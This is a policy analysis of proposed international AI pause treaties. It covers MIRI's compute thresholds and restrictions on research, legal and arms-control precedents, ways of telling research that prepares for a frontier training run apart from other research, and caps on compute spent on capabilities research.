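The bands fit a separate rule on hardware, which would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. A group with 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP within weeks but would need years to reach 10^24. The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was close to the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low as a buffer against better algorithms.

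The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", so the agency could add up the runs in a sweep. Two hundred runs of 10^20 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. But the draft gives no figure for "large-scale", and it is unclear whether a set of ablations or scaling-law runs would count as a search. Meta's scaling-law runs for Llama 3, for example, would have needed approval only if the agency added them together.

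Developers could also keep experimenting on their existing frontier models. Only new training appears to count toward the post-training limits, so Meta's method of testing a small dataset on a half-trained model would need no approval if the model predated the agreement.

### A list of approved methods

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agency would maintain. This rule would interrupt the usual path from a small experiment to a large model. DeepSeek's trillion-token test of its new layer connections may have been large enough to need approval, and if so, the inspectors would have had to refuse it because the design was new. Until the agency added the design to its list, DeepSeek could have used it only in smaller runs. An unlisted method in a declared run would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

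The whitelist would stop developers from using a discovery in larger runs, but not from making it. A developer could save its results until the agreement ended or its country left. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. They could remove its chips, but its researchers would almost certainly retain what they had learned.

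A related version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of this version has the same three bands but no whitelist, and a run in the middle band becomes legal if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. Only the separate research rule would therefore prevent a developer from seeking permission to test a new method at up to 10^24 FLOP.

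### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII of MIRI's agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such systems
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, for example across many scattered clusters, or for getting around the compute thresholds
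- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Ablations and architecture research belong under the first heading. The other three mainly protect the agency's ability to find and monitor chips.

The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Safety research has no similar exemption. A safety team could ask for an exception to the limits on training, but a training method that made models both safer and more capable might still be restricted.

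The agency's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify every restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the division monitor and review it. They would have to stop banned work, and nobody in a member country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The article gives no test for deciding between the two classes.

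The division could also change the boundaries, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. In an emergency, the agency's director could restrict a new subject immediately, but the restriction would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore protect a line of research that its own developers cared about.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. One is that the compute needed for a given capability is falling steadily, by a factor of three each year on their assumption. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so in three and a half to five years a home computer could do what 16 H100s do today. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

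Their second reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress. An agency that lowers its thresholds every year can keep up with a steady trend but may get no warning of a jump. Their third reason is that an approach to AI other than today's deep learning might need far less compute, in which case limits on chips would not stop it.

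### One ablation under the agreement

Suppose a language model developer wants to test a new way of passing signals between layers. It trains two models, one with the change and one without. Each has a billion parameters and is trained on about 17 billion tokens, which takes 10^20 FLOP, or about nine hours on eight H100s at Meta's rate.

These runs are within the size limits. Each is a hundredth of the reporting threshold, the whitelist does not apply, and eight H100s are half the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility.

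The subject is harder to judge. A language model is a general-purpose system, so Article VIII applies if the change would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. If the new design reaches the same loss with 20 per cent less compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency, few people would call that dramatic, so the experiment is probably legal. But ten such improvements would make training more than 9 times as efficient if their effects did not overlap, and a division that judged each experiment separately might permit them all.

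The developer also has to know whether the research is restricted before starting it, when the result is still unknown. People run ablations because they cannot predict whether the gain will be 1.25, or nothing, or will grow with scale as the Transformer's did.

The other version of the treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It*, avoids the question of degree. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That wording plainly restricts the ablation. It also restricts a graduate student's attempt to make an existing frontier model slightly cheaper to run, if it changes the methods used to create such models.

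Suppose the developer instead tests the same change in a translation model. Translation is a specific application, so the exemption might cover it. The Transformer's inventors were working on translation in 2017, and their published experiments together used less compute than either run in this example. MIRI's agreement would have allowed experiments of that size, and an official reviewing the proposal beforehand might well have classified it as a harmless application. The Greek-English study of architectural parts would present the same problem today.

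The developer could run the ablation under monitoring if the division classified it as controlled. If the division banned it, running it would be illegal, even though one server can finish it overnight.

### Vague boundaries and discretion

The most obvious objection to Article VIII is that its main terms are vague. Scher and colleagues reply that the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and keep adjusting the boundaries as AI changed. They compare the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose officials decide day to day which nuclear information is secret. In a later paper on verification, Scher sets aside the question of which research to restrict, so MIRI has still not drawn the most important boundary in its proposal.

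Treaties often leave the details of what they cover to an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lists named chemicals, and an inspector can check a chemical's formula against the list. Training methods are harder to list because a new method may have no name yet, and two methods that look alike can have very different effects.

Critics can also object that the division would interpret a prohibition, change it and decide whom it covers. The two governments' vetoes limit this power, but they don't help a researcher who thinks the division has made a mistake. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, including the tracking of researchers. They answer that superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. That is a reason to prefer their agreement to no agreement,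 but a weaker reason to prefer it to a treaty that limits only compute, which would also be meant to prevent superintelligence and would need less surveillance.

A third worry is that researchers would avoid lawful work close to the boundary, especially if they could be imprisoned for a mistake. The agreement partly depends on this effect. Scher expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, although he calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

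A cut of that size would make the compute limit last much longer. With methods improving threefold each year, runs under the limit would match today's largest in under six years. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 57 years. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers duplicate less of each other's work when there are fewer of them. If a tenth of the effort produced a third of the progress, the limit would last about 17 years.

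The authors hope the restrictions would do "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They would hinder some alignment research, since alignment researchers also train models and invent training methods.

### Treaties that limit only compute

A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MIRI's, and require safeguards such as audits and risk assessments above 10^21 FLOP. It would also prohibit human-level AI regardless of how much compute the developer used. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not forbid it. Under this treaty, the 10^20 FLOP ablation would be legal, and the developer could publish the result.

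Miotti and Wasil expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous systems, so they proposed that the member states meet at least once a year to review the 10^24 FLOP limit. If methods improved threefold each year, the members would have to cut the limit by two thirds annually. Hugging Face's phone model would become illegal after a year and a half. After a little over six years, the ban would begin at 10^21 FLOP, where the safeguards now start.

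A treaty that relies on a falling limit doesn't have to define forbidden research, but the limit also restricts people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would let Hugging Face train its phone model indefinitely if inspectors approved the run and every method in it was on the whitelist. Under a falling limit, member states would also have to agree on each cut, and each cut would make more of their own companies' work illegal. A government that found this hard might leave the limit unchanged, and the treaty would slowly stop working.

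### American free-speech law

A country that joined MIRI's agreement would have to turn Article VIII into domestic law. In the United States, that law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Signing a treaty would not change this. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion held that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits.

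Publication is the hardest part to restrict. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a law letting officials classify AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. To defend one, the government has to show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might manage this for a method that let anyone build superintelligence on a home computer, but it would struggle with an ablation that reduced compute by 20 per cent, because the danger comes from hundreds of such results together and no single one is an immediate threat.

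Computer code has some protection too. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged an export rule that required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, his encryption algorithm. A federal court agreed that his code was speech. The appeal judges did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Their ruling is not binding, but later courts have also treated code as partly expressive and partly functional. Mark and Scher conclude that training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, are probably protected, while a model's weights are probably not. The government would therefore find it easier to control the two models in the ablation than the paper that described them.

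A government would also find it easier to control training than publication. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for AI models, like those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, if developers had proper procedures for challenging a refusal. By the same reasoning, a ban on running certain experiments would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on writing about them. A researcher could still argue that the experiment and the paper are one activity, particularly at a university, where academic freedom strengthens the argument.

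Congress would have to pass a new law for either system, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such large powers under old laws. Mark and Scher also warn that the ordinary process for making regulations may be too slow for AI. If adding a subject to the list of banned research took a year, frontier developers would have finished with that subject long before then. MIRI hosts a later version of their analysis under the title *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and describes it as a starting point on a topic outside its governance team's expertise.

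### Secret physics and secret patents

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, until officials decide it is safe to release. Scher and colleagues use this law as their main precedent for Article VIII.

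Nobody knows whether the born-secret rule would survive a full challenge in court. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Prosecutions are rare, and Mark and Scher point out that a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret it is trying to protect.

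Secrecy had perhaps its greatest effect before the law existed. In 1940, physicists around Leo Szilard decided to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Withholding the result mattered because it was difficult to reproduce. By contrast, a rival AI developer would need to learn only which new layer design to try, and could then repeat the 10^20 FLOP ablation in a night.

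Physical scarcity also reinforced nuclear secrecy. As Mark and Scher note, much of the basic science of the bomb was public before the war, but building the weapon took an enormous industrial effort. The need for chips limits frontier training runs in a similar way, but it does little to limit an ablation that needs only eight.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers discoveries outside nuclear physics. It lets the government put a secrecy order on a patent application if publishing it could harm national security. The order can stop the inventor from publishing or even using the invention. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But the law depends on inventors applying for a patent, and an AI developer could instead keep a better training method as a trade secret and use it in its next model without any official seeing it.

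### The nuclear test ban

Arms-control negotiators have had to choose between banning a large, visible event and banning the work that leads up to it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also covered underground tests. Its first article forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not mention research, design or preparation.

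During the negotiations in Geneva, some governments proposed that the treaty also ban preparations for a test, and India wanted it to end all improvement of nuclear weapons, including improvement without explosions. The final text contains neither ban, which is partly why India refused to sign.

A ban on preparation would have been hard to define because the tunnels, instruments and trained crews at a test site can also support experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. The United States also did not want such a ban, and the Clinton administration made its support for the treaty conditional on keeping the ability to resume testing.

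Subcritical experiments are the best-known activity that the treaty does not ban. Scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, but in a way that cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion for the treaty to prohibit. The United States began a series of these experiments in 1997, and combines them with computer simulations to check that its ageing weapons still work. Critics have long complained that they could also help to improve weapons. The treaty's preamble, by contrast, expresses the hope that ending explosive tests will constrain the development of new designs, since a government may not trust a weapon it has never tested.

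An ablation, like a subcritical nuclear experiment, yields knowledge about a larger event that the rules forbid. Between 1998 and 2023, only North Korea carried out nuclear test explosions, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was not in force. That record gives some support to a pause that bans only large training runs.

But such a pause would be weaker than the test ban. The test ban has a natural boundary because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, while a model doesn't change in any particular way at a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Without explosive tests, weapon designers mostly maintain designs that they tested long ago, but AI developers can use small runs to find new designs and forecast how well those designs will work. The test ban is also meant to be permanent, whereas developers can do the large run they have been preparing for once a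 temporary pause ends.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has also tried to pause research based on its expected results. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In October 2014 the White House announced that it would give no new funding to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route. It also asked researchers who already had funding, public or private, to stop voluntarily.

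The pause did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. Some of the MERS work, for example, involved adapting the virus to infect mice so that scientists could test treatments. Officials reversed themselves on nearly half of the projects even though the pause named only three viruses and one kind of effect, which are far narrower terms than those of Article VIII.

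The most bitter dispute concerned experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the NIH funded through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. In 2016 the NIH asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's plan to create hybrid bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not. The NIH agreed, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. One hybrid later made mice sicker than the original had. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Scientists and politicians still disagree about whether the work was gain-of-function research.

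The NIH's condition is nonetheless a useful idea for AI. A regulator could permit an ablation on condition that the developer stops and reports if the new method saves more than, say, half of the compute. Nobody would have to predict the result. The regulator would still depend on the developer to report honestly, and the report would come only after researchers had discovered the better training method, which they cannot unlearn in the way that a laboratory can destroy a dangerous virus.

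The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. It could act quickly in 2014 because it was withholding its own money, which raises far fewer constitutional problems than banning research. A funding pause would have little effect on frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their experiments with private money. It would mainly affect universities, where few researchers are preparing a frontier training run.

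## Telling preparation for a large run apart from other research

A ban on a research subject applies equally to everyone who studies it. A rule against research on layer connections would restrict DeepSeek, which tests them for its next frontier model, and also a doctoral student who will never train one. To stop only the company's work, a regulator needs another criterion. It could consider the researchers' intent, the content of the experiment, its likely effect on capabilities, its place in a series of runs, or the organisation that carries it out.

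### What each test needs and where it fails

Intent comes closest to what the rule is meant to cover, because research is preparatory only if someone would use its results in a later frontier run. An inspector would look for evidence of intent in project proposals, planning documents, messages and interviews. Large companies plan their models months ahead, so these records may name the model that an experiment is for. But a team can hide its purpose by stating a harmless one in its proposal. Colleagues may also use a result in a frontier run a year later, even if the team that produced it had no such purpose. AI agents make intent harder to establish, because an agent may start hundreds of experiments from one broad instruction. The only record of human intent may then be a sentence about making training faster.

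The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem. It permits toxic chemicals for peaceful uses "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so inspectors can compare a stated purpose with something they can measure. An AI regulator could do the same. If a team says it needs two small models to try out a lie detector but trains forty in a range of sizes, it would have to explain why.

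In a content test, an inspector compares the code, the training settings and a description of the data with a list of restricted subjects, such as MIRI's. The inspector can do this before the run starts, without guessing at motives. The weakness is that the same code can serve very different purposes. A script that trains eight small models to study how models represent grammar could, with almost no changes, train them to fit a scaling law.

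Most people who want a pause care about the likely effect on capabilities. The Institute for Progress wants a rule of this kind for automated AI research, with thresholds for the activities most likely to pose severe risks. It suggests that concrete thresholds could help opponents agree, since some of them disagree mainly about how much automation will speed up progress. Someone who expects little speed-up can accept a threshold because they don't expect any company to reach it.

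For a single experiment, though, an effect test has the same problem as MIRI's Article VIII: nobody knows the result until it is too late to stop the experiment. A negative result can also help a developer prepare. If an ablation shows that a new design is worthless, the developer knows to leave it out of a frontier run, but an inspector looking for improvements would record no effect.

An inspector needs a fairly complete log of a developer's runs, with their sizes, dates, code and data, to judge an experiment by its place in a series. A developer can hardly plan a frontier run without many related experiments, and together these may reveal a plan that no single run would. But the pattern takes time to appear, and much of the preparation may be over before anyone notices the pattern. A developer can also split the series among several teams, or learn what it needs from one well-chosen ablation.

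Establishing who performs the work is much easier. A regulator could list the companies that have enough chips for a frontier run and treat their research as preparation. Ownership records and chip counts would provide most of the evidence, and the rule would not affect universities. But it would also cover research by the companies' safety teams. And a company on the list could pay a startup or a university to run its ablations, or read what they publish.

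### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield have made the most careful attempt to turn such tests into a working definition. They want to slow AI by restricting how much compute AI companies spend on improving capabilities, through either legislation or voluntary commitments, and either would need a standard account of which uses of compute are "capabilities activities". They set three aims for it:

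- A substantial cut in the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the restriction.
- The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts would mostly classify an activity the same way.

The last aim requires experts to agree only on how the definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities. Westover and Sheffield say their definition does not measure whether a piece of work will improve AI, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for that. They have largely given up on judging individual projects by their effect and hope to get the total effect right.

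Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities activities leaves out external access (use of the models by people outside the company), narrow safety activities and narrow product development, although counting everything an AI company does would meet all three aims. They exempt external access because it spreads power, and knowledge of what the models can do, beyond the company. They would consider counting narrow safety activities, narrow product development or both if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

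Exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development depend heavily on how "narrow" is defined. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An exemption for anything that makes models safer or better behaved would have covered one of the most useful advances in post-training. Product development has the same problem. A plug-in that lets an existing model edit spreadsheets is narrow, but a general improvement in coding ability helps a company's AI research as well as its coding product.

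Westover and Sheffield would count a project when it is unclear whether it qualifies. This makes sense for a limit on compute, where a wrongly included project uses up part of the company's allowance but can still go ahead. Under a ban, the same rule would stop the project. If a regulator copied their definition into a ban on preparatory research, each mistake would therefore do far more harm than they had in mind.

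They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, and care little how the definition classifies them. At a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, an ablation that compares two models at 10^20 FLOP each takes about as much compute as the company uses in half a second. That is too little to matter under any limit on total compute, but thousands of ablations a day would add up. The principle is therefore safe only if "activity" means a whole line of work and companies cannot split that line into small pieces that each count as negligible.

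Some research that used little compute, such as AdamW and the Transformer, has mattered a lot, so "negligible" can describe the compute but not the result. The best defence of the principle is that a developer usually has to confirm a small-scale discovery in larger runs before relying on it, and those runs would count. That defence fails if the pause is temporary, because the developer can do the larger runs once it ends.

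### A broader definition

Larsen and Dean, who on the same day published a proposal to limit capabilities compute, define it as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, but they don't think the exact wording matters much, so long as a company can't gain large improvements from compute that it reports as something else.

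Their wording does leave it unclear how to classify a project that benefits capabilities very slightly. Such a project has a positive effect, but the effect may be minimal, and they describe "non-capabilities R&D" as work with minimal effects on capabilities. An auditor who took "any positive effect" literally would classify almost all safety research that involved training models as capabilities research. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay aimed partly at capabilities researchers, points to past and current projects that advanced both safety and capabilities, and encourages people to look for more. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, all such projects would be capabilities research, while Westover and Sheffield might exempt some of them as narrow safety work.

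The figures that companies report would depend on how they classify projects that serve both safety and capabilities. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the July week it measured. If a third of that compute went to work that also helped capabilities, a strict reading of Larsen and Dean would reduce the figure to 4 per cent. Lifland's simpler division into AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference would not settle how to classify these mixed projects. Gan's economic model avoids the difficulty by treating safety and capability research as separate uses of compute, but real projects often serve both.

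To discourage companies from mislabelling their work, Larsen and Dean propose that each report include short descriptions of about thirty of the company's non-capabilities projects. Outsiders could then say whether they thought the labels were right. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, so a single ablation would rarely appear. A project that used 1 per cent of the non-capabilities compute would have about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in any one report. With a report every two weeks, it would almost certainly appear within a year.

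### Six kinds of research under the five tests

Suppose a frontier developer does the first five pieces of work in this table and a university does the last. Each entry is a rough judgment of whether the test would count the work as preparation for a frontier run.

| | Intent | Content | Likely effect | Place in a series | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser ablation at 10^20 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
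| Learning-rate sweep at four model sizes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small models for interpretability | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Cheaper inference | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Building reinforcement learning tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| University architecture paper | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |

None of the six gets the same answer from every test.

The optimiser ablation compares two rules for adjusting a model's parameters. Its purpose and subject are clear, and both definitions would count it as preparation for a large run. A test that looked for a series of runs would miss it, because it has only two runs, both the same size.

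The learning-rate sweep is nearly the opposite case. Suppose the team tries five rates on models of 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, the twenty runs take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or two days on eight H100s. The runs use no new methods, so a ban on developing better training methods might not apply. Yet the team needs the results to set the rate for a much larger model. A developer building a small model to run on phones might do exactly the same sweep.

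Suppose the interpretability researchers train several copies of a small model to see whether the same internal structures form each time. This looks like the narrow safety work that Westover and Sheffield would exempt. Most such work probably does little for capabilities, but some of it contributes more. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, then tested their architecture on that skill while developing it. Larsen and Dean's definition would cover such research if anyone could foresee the benefit, but the interpretability team probably could not.

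A company can honestly say that its research on cheaper inference is for customers, and some of it would pass as narrow product development. But reinforcement learning also uses inference, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. If generating the attempts takes 70 per cent of a run's compute and a new method halves that amount, the run needs 35 per cent less compute, and the same compute budget allows about one and a half times as much training. The method also makes the company's research agents cheaper to run. Larsen and Dean's wording covers these benefits, so an auditor who followed it closely would count work that the company did entirely for its customers.

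A compute rule handles reinforcement learning tasks worst. A task might be a broken program with an automatic check of whether the model has repaired it. People can write thousands of these with almost no compute. Larsen and Dean would count the compute used to generate such data with AI models, which may be considerable, but tasks written by hand would add almost nothing to a company's compute figures. Westover and Sheffield's treatment of low-compute work would also permit them. The tasks don't improve a model until a developer trains on them, and a lasting limit would count that training. But during a six-month pause, a developer could build up a large stock of tasks and train on all of them afterwards. A test based on who does the work might also miss tasks written by a contractor.

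The university paper proposes a new architecture and tests it on small models. Its subject is as close to frontier pre-training as the optimiser ablation's. Both definitions cover only AI companies, so neither would count the paper, but both would count a frontier developer's own tests of the architecture.

The performer test and the intent test give different results only for interpretability and inference, where a frontier company does the work for some purpose other than its next large run. Westover and Sheffield's exceptions for narrow safety and narrow product work are meant for roughly these cases. In practice, their definition is close to a performer test with exemptions that the company has to qualify for. Asking who is doing the work before asking why seems sensible, because it's much easier to find out who owns the chips than what a researcher intends.

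### Signs of preparation

An inspector with a log of training runs could look for three signs that a series is preparation for a larger run: model sizes that rise in regular steps, a curve fitted to the results and extended far beyond the largest run, and code shared with the company's frontier models. All three were probably present when Meta planned Llama 3, but the inspector would also need to know how often they appear in other research.

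Regular steps in model size are common in ordinary research. Anyone who wants to know whether a finding depends on scale has to train models at several sizes, and it's natural to make each model two or ten times the size of the last. The grid of small models in the multilingual study is one example.

Fitted curves are hardly better evidence that a developer is preparing for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues extended theirs much further than Meta did, but only to explain past progress, so an inspector who judged by the length of the extrapolation would have suspected them more than Meta. Fitting a curve also takes a few seconds on a laptop, so a developer that wants to hide it can use a computer that the inspector can't see.

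Outside the frontier companies, shared training code is a better sign of preparation for a large run than it is inside them. Few universities have a frontier company's private training code, although many use parts of designs that DeepSeek and Meta have published. Within a company, the safety team is likely to use the same code as everyone else because that code already runs on the company's chips.

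Some other details would be harder to attribute to ordinary research. Academics usually extrapolate a scaling curve to compare two methods, while developers extrapolate it to a particular compute budget. If a team forecasts the loss at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the company has reserved enough chips for a run of that size in March, that suggests it is preparing for the run. Tests on the company's private mixture of training data also suggest preparation, as does a sweep whose best setting is copied into the plan for the next model. Because this evidence concerns the company's plans, an inspector would need access to documents as well as a log of runs.

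### How often the signs would mislead

Even when signs fit preparation very well, most of the research that shows them can be innocent if innocent research is much more common. Suppose a verifier receives records of 1,000 series of experiments in a year from universities, small companies and frontier developers, and 50 of the series are preparation for a frontier run. Suppose the three signs appear together in 80 per cent of the preparatory series and 10 per cent of the others. These rates are guesses, since none of the proposals includes estimates of them.

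The verifier would flag 40 of the 50 preparatory series and 95 of the other 950, so only 30 per cent of the 135 flagged series would be preparation. This share depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the signs appeared in only 2 per cent of the other series, the verifier would flag 19 of them, and 68 per cent of the flagged series would be preparation.

The numbers are quite different inside one frontier developer. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 series are preparatory, and the signs appear in 30 per cent of the other 400 because everyone shares the same code. The table also shows how the numbers for the first group might change if developers learned to avoid the signs and only 20 per cent of preparatory series still showed them.

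| | All developers and universities | One frontier developer | All, after developers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory series out of 1,000 | 50 | 600 | 50 |
| Preparatory series flagged | 40 | 480 | 10 |
| Other series flagged | 95 | 120 | 95 |
| Share of flagged series that are preparatory | 30% | 80% | 10% |

The signs are less distinctive at the frontier developer, but a flag there is far more likely to be right because so much of the company's research is preparation. Of the 400 series without the signs, 120 would still be preparation, so a company that wanted an exemption would have to offer better evidence than a log without the signs.

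An inspector also shouldn't count the signs as independent evidence. Researchers who train models in regular steps often do so to fit a curve, so once the inspector has seen the steps, the curve adds little. A developer could also easily avoid showing the signs, because a scaling law fits just as well to runs of irregular size, and each team could be given its own copy of the code. Westover and Sheffield want their definition to withstand this relabelling, and a rule that relied on these signs would not withstand it for long.

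How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged team. If flagged teams had to stop, the verifier in the first example would halt 95 harmless projects to catch 40 preparatory ones. If an inspector instead spent two days reading each flagged team's plans and asking questions, the 135 inquiries would take 270 working days, a little more than one inspector works in a year.

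## Rules that limit the amount of research compute

A regulator can limit the total computing power a developer may use for capabilities R&D, rather than judge individual experiments. The developer then chooses which experiments to run within that limit. Larsen and Dean published the most detailed version of such a cap in November 2026, though they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

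### What counts towards the cap

Each AI company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. It would measure the jobs in chip-hours rather than FLOP, and count an hour on a faster chip for more, so that it could add up different hardware in H100-equivalents. The company would sort the jobs by use and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

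Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap with a made-up company that shifts most of its research compute to other uses:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98 and 99 per cent. The remainder appears to be customer work whose outputs the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities compute, which brings their totals for that category to 66 and 20 per cent.

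A cap on chip-hours would cover work that a FLOP threshold misses. ZeRO used almost no FLOP but occupied about fifty H100s, and all of that time would count. Failed runs would also count, as would the chip time used by AI agents that design and monitor experiments, so a company could not escape the cap by replacing experiments with more agents.

### Ten thousand small runs

Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and may use 15 per cent of them for capabilities R&D. Over two weeks it has 14 million chip-days, so its allowance is 2.1 million. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 290 chip-days at the rate Meta achieved. Doing 10,000 such runs in the two weeks, or about 700 a day, would take 2.9 million chip-days. That is 21 per cent of the company's compute, which exceeds the cap.

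A pause with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would permit all of those runs. To obey the cap on research compute, the company would have to cut the number of runs to about 7,300 or make them smaller, and it would have no compute left for agents, data generation or a final training run.

However, the cap does not forbid the final run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much compute as the 10,000 small runs combined, so the company could do it by pausing all other capabilities R&D for a little under three weeks. Stopping frontier training would require a threshold as well as a cap.

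### Where the estimate of one year comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on research compute from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. The cap would take away about three quarters of a company's research compute, but the delay is limited because research slows by less than its compute does, and the compute later recovers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

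labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Cutting capabilities R&D from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's compute would leave it with 23 per cent of the compute it had before. With the same amount of labour, progress would continue at 52 per cent of its old speed. It would be slower still if the company also had to run fewer AI agents, since they supply much of the labour.

A cap on the share of compute also loosens as the company gets more chips. If its total compute doubles every six months, 15 per cent of the new total will equal 64 per cent of the original total after about 13 months. The company can speed this up by buying more hardware. A cap on the number of chips used for research would avoid this problem, but it would become much stricter each year relative to the company's size.

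*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model to forecast AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete. In this model, progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In a model like this, a one-time cut in the research share puts the company about 13 months behind its old path, the time its research compute takes to grow back, and it then progresses as fast as before.

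Gan's economic model gives a shorter delay. If AI would otherwise take 18 months to go from fully automated coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, the same cut at the start of that period adds about nine months.

These figures are fairly close to a year, but each depends on how strongly research responds to compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If AI labour can easily replace experiments, the delay will be shorter. Tadepalli thinks compute matters a great deal. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the company would also have expanded its research compute to keep its more productive researchers supplied, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If so, restricting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

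### Experiments that fit inside the cap

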